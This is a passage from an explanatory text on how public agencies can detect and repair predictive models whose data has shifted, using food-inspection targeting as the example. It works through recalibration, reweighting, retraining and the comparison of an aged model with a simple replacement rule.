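A food department could ask inspectors to fill in both the old and new forms on the same visits for a few weeks. If 156 of 1,000 inspections find a critical violation under the old rules and 115 do under the new ones, the rule change alone would lower a citation rate of 15.6% to about 11.5%, a ratio of 0.74. If the department then records 13.6% the following year, the other two points must have another cause, such as owners becoming less careful or inspectors becoming stricter.

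The ratio is an average, but repairing the model requires information about which cases changed. Suppose 110 of the 156 old critical violations also count under the new rules, and five visits with no critical violation under the old rules have one under the new. An analyst could then give each old critical violation a 71% chance of counting today, and each old inspection with no critical violation a 0.6% chance of having one under the new rules. If these chances differ between cafés and hotels, the analyst needs enough double-coded visits to estimate them separately.

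Double coding has to start before the old form goes out of use. It also can't detect whether the new rules changed what owners do, because both codes describe the same visit. If random inspections show a drop, pairs show no change in strictness, and double coding gives a ratio near 1, the most likely remaining explanation is that owners' conduct improved.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| What changed | Repair | Main difficulty |
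|---|---|---|
| Names or numbers of codes | Translate the old records | One old code may match parts of several new ones |
| Mix of premises | Reweight old records and inspect any new types | A few records may get very large weights |
| Legal definition | Apply the new limit to old readings, or recalibrate | Pass-or-fail records contain no readings |
| Conduct, by a similar amount everywhere | Recalibrate | The change may be uneven |
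| Conduct or definition, unevenly | Retrain on recent records | There may be too few |
| Strictness | Restore a common standard among inspectors | The department must first measure strictness |
| The outcome itself no longer exists | Suspend the model | Something else must choose the cases |

Translating codes takes the least work of any repair and should come first, because every other repair depends on each column having the same meaning throughout the data. Researchers proposed this for Chicago's model after the 2018 food code.

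Reweighting makes estimates less precise. In the example of cafés and food trucks, cafés make up 80% of the old records and 20% of the new ones, so each old café counts as a quarter of a record and each old truck counts as four. A weighted average of 10,000 old records is then only about as precise as an ordinary average of 3,100. Reweighting also makes sense only if the link between the model's inputs and the outcome is the same as before.

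If inspectors' strictness has changed, the problem is in the service. Refitting the model would make the problem worse, as in the earlier threshold example, so a department can keep using the old scores while it trains inspectors to a common standard.

A more sophisticated algorithm is unlikely to replace this work. Wang, Liu and colleagues' *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2025 revision of the WhyShift study, covers 45 methods and 172 pairs of datasets. Several of the methods were designed to withstand distribution shifts, but they did no better than ordinary ones. Cai and colleagues found one reason in a test on satellite images. A method that made the model represent old and new images similarly reduced the loss of accuracy from the changed mix of images, but increased the loss from the changed link between images and their labels. Overall accuracy on the new images did not improve.

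### Recalibrating a score

Recalibration changes the level of the predictions and keeps their order. The simplest version adds the same number to every prediction's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the average citation rate falls from 15.6% to 11.52%:

ln(0.1152 / 0.8848) − ln(0.156 / 0.844) = −2.04 − (−1.69) = −0.35

The analyst subtracts 0.35 from each restaurant's log-odds. A restaurant with a score of 40% has log-odds of −0.41. Subtracting 0.35 gives −0.76, so its new score is 32%.

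This is only approximate. Suppose half the restaurants have a score of 5% and half have a score of 26.2%, for an average of 15.6%. After the subtraction, the scores are 3.6% and 20.0%, which average 11.8%. Bringing the average down to 11.52% requires subtracting about 0.38, a value that software can find by trial and error.

The method also assumes a label shift, in which fewer premises are in breach but those in breach look the same as before. Subtracting 0.35 is exactly right in that case. If strictness fell from 70% to 49.6% instead, a restaurant with an old score of 40% would have a 56% chance of being in breach, and inspectors would now cite such restaurants 28.6% of the time. The average drop is the same in both cases, but the right score for this restaurant is 32% after the label shift and about 29% after the fall in strictness.

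Recalibration needs little data. About 1,100 new inspections would be enough to estimate the new average citation rate to within 1.9 percentage points. Those inspections would include only about 127 citations, which is very few for estimating all 16 coefficients in a model like Chicago's. An analyst can also adjust the spread of the predictions, which requires estimating a second number. Neither adjustment can fix a model that ranks cases in the wrong order, which was part of the problem with the Chicago arrest models.

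### Long history or recent records

Retraining can correct the order, but the analyst has to decide how much old data to include. Suppose inspectors cited some type of premises 15.6% of the time for years and now cite it 11.52% of the time. The old average is wrong by 4.1 points, however many records it is based on. An average of recent inspections doesn't have this bias, but it varies by chance. After about 61 recent inspections, its typical error is also 4.1 points, and with more inspections it becomes more accurate than the old average. If the rate had dropped by only one point, the recent average would need about 1,250 inspections to match the old one's accuracy.

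A model has to learn many such rates at once. If the rates for 16 types of premises had all changed by 4.1 points, the department would need about 1,000 recent inspections, spread evenly across the types, before using them alone worked better than including the older records. Recent records alone are therefore soon the better choice after a large change, but a long history is worth keeping after a small one.

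The analyst can also combine the recent records with the old average. With 200 recent inspections of one type, the best mixture gives them 77% of the weight and the old average 23%, and lowers the typical error from 2.3 to 2.0 points. Finding those weights requires knowing the size of the change, which the recent records measure poorly. Henderson and colleagues suggest giving less weight to a period that doesn't represent the wider population. The months of a pandemic might be an example. If a new law has a known starting date, the analyst can instead add a feature for whether an inspection came after that date. The model then learns a new overall level from the recent records and everything else from the full history.

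When new outcomes are expensive to collect, it matters which cases the department examines. Liu and colleagues added 250 records from Puerto Rico to their Californian training data. Accuracy improved more when they chose these records from the group in which the link between inputs and outcome had changed most than when they chose them at random. A food department could concentrate extra visits on the types of premises that a new rule affects, as long as it accounts for this selection when it estimates citywide rates.

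Retraining everything can also break what still works. Singh and colleagues took a model of public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana and compared three ways of updating it:

| | AUC, everyone | AUC, group harmed by full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.692 | – |
| Full retraining | 0.730 | 0.418 |
| Retraining for everyone, on employment variables only | 0.730 | – |
| Update only for the affected group and variables | 0.748 | 0.664 |

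Full retraining improved the model overall but made it worse than chance for one group. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because that group was small and the margins of error overlap, both for its two figures and for the overall figures. But the warning is reasonable, and an agency can check for such harm before it replaces a model. *TRACE* (2026) offers a method for when only the mix has changed. It separates the effect of the new data from the effect of retraining, and uses both to predict how much worse the new model will do on the old population. The prediction tracked the real loss closely in tests on artificial data and images. The method doesn't apply after a change in the law, since it assumes that the link stays the same.

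Differences between groups also need to be checked again. Barrainkua and colleagues warn that a model can meet a fairness standard on its training data and violate it after the data change. The national income model in *Retiring Adult* is a milder case. Its gap between racial groups stayed almost constant from 2014 to 2018 while its accuracy fell.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models decline, describes simulations of drift that suggest models need regular monitoring and retraining. A fixed retraining schedule like Ofsted's is easy to run, but it means refitting the model whether or not anyone has found out why the records changed.

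### Comparing an aged model with its replacement

A department that suspends a model needs another way to choose which premises to inspect, so it has to compare the aged model with that alternative. Suppose a department can inspect 1,000 premises a year. When the model was new, 30% of the premises it chose were in breach, and now 24% are. Choosing those that have gone longest without an inspection would find breaches at 20% of premises, and choosing at random would find them at 15%. The model has declined, but replacing it with the longest-wait rule would mean finding 40 fewer breaches a year.

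Human judgement also becomes outdated. Henderson and colleagues point out that agencies without a formal algorithm already select cases by habit and intuition. They argue that a formal system is easier to examine and correct, while informal selection tends to favour the status quo and escape criticism. But staff have the clear advantage that they can read a memo about a new law and act on it the same day.

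A department can compare the model and the rule by drawing up a list from each and sending inspectors to premises from both, without telling them which list each came from. Reliably distinguishing a breach rate of 24% from one of 20% takes about 1,700 visits per list. Premises that appear on both lists don't help the comparison, so the department can limit it to those that appear on only one. If half of each list is shared, and 28% of the shared premises are in breach, the rates for the rest must be 20% for the model and 12% for the rule. Distinguishing those rates takes only about 325 visits per list.

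A model that has become inaccurate may still be fit for some uses. If a court's scores greatly overstate every defendant's risk of missing a hearing but still rank defendants well, the court could stop using fixed cut-offs to decide on detention and keep using the ranking to decide who gets help with transport to a hearing.

A department can also keep a suspended model producing scores that nobody acts on. Inspectors then choose premises without using the scores, so the model can't influence what they find. After a few months, the department can compare the scores with the inspectors' findings and decide whether the model is worth repairing again. It can't make this comparison if it deletes the model immediately upon suspending it, as agencies may be tempted to do after bad publicity.
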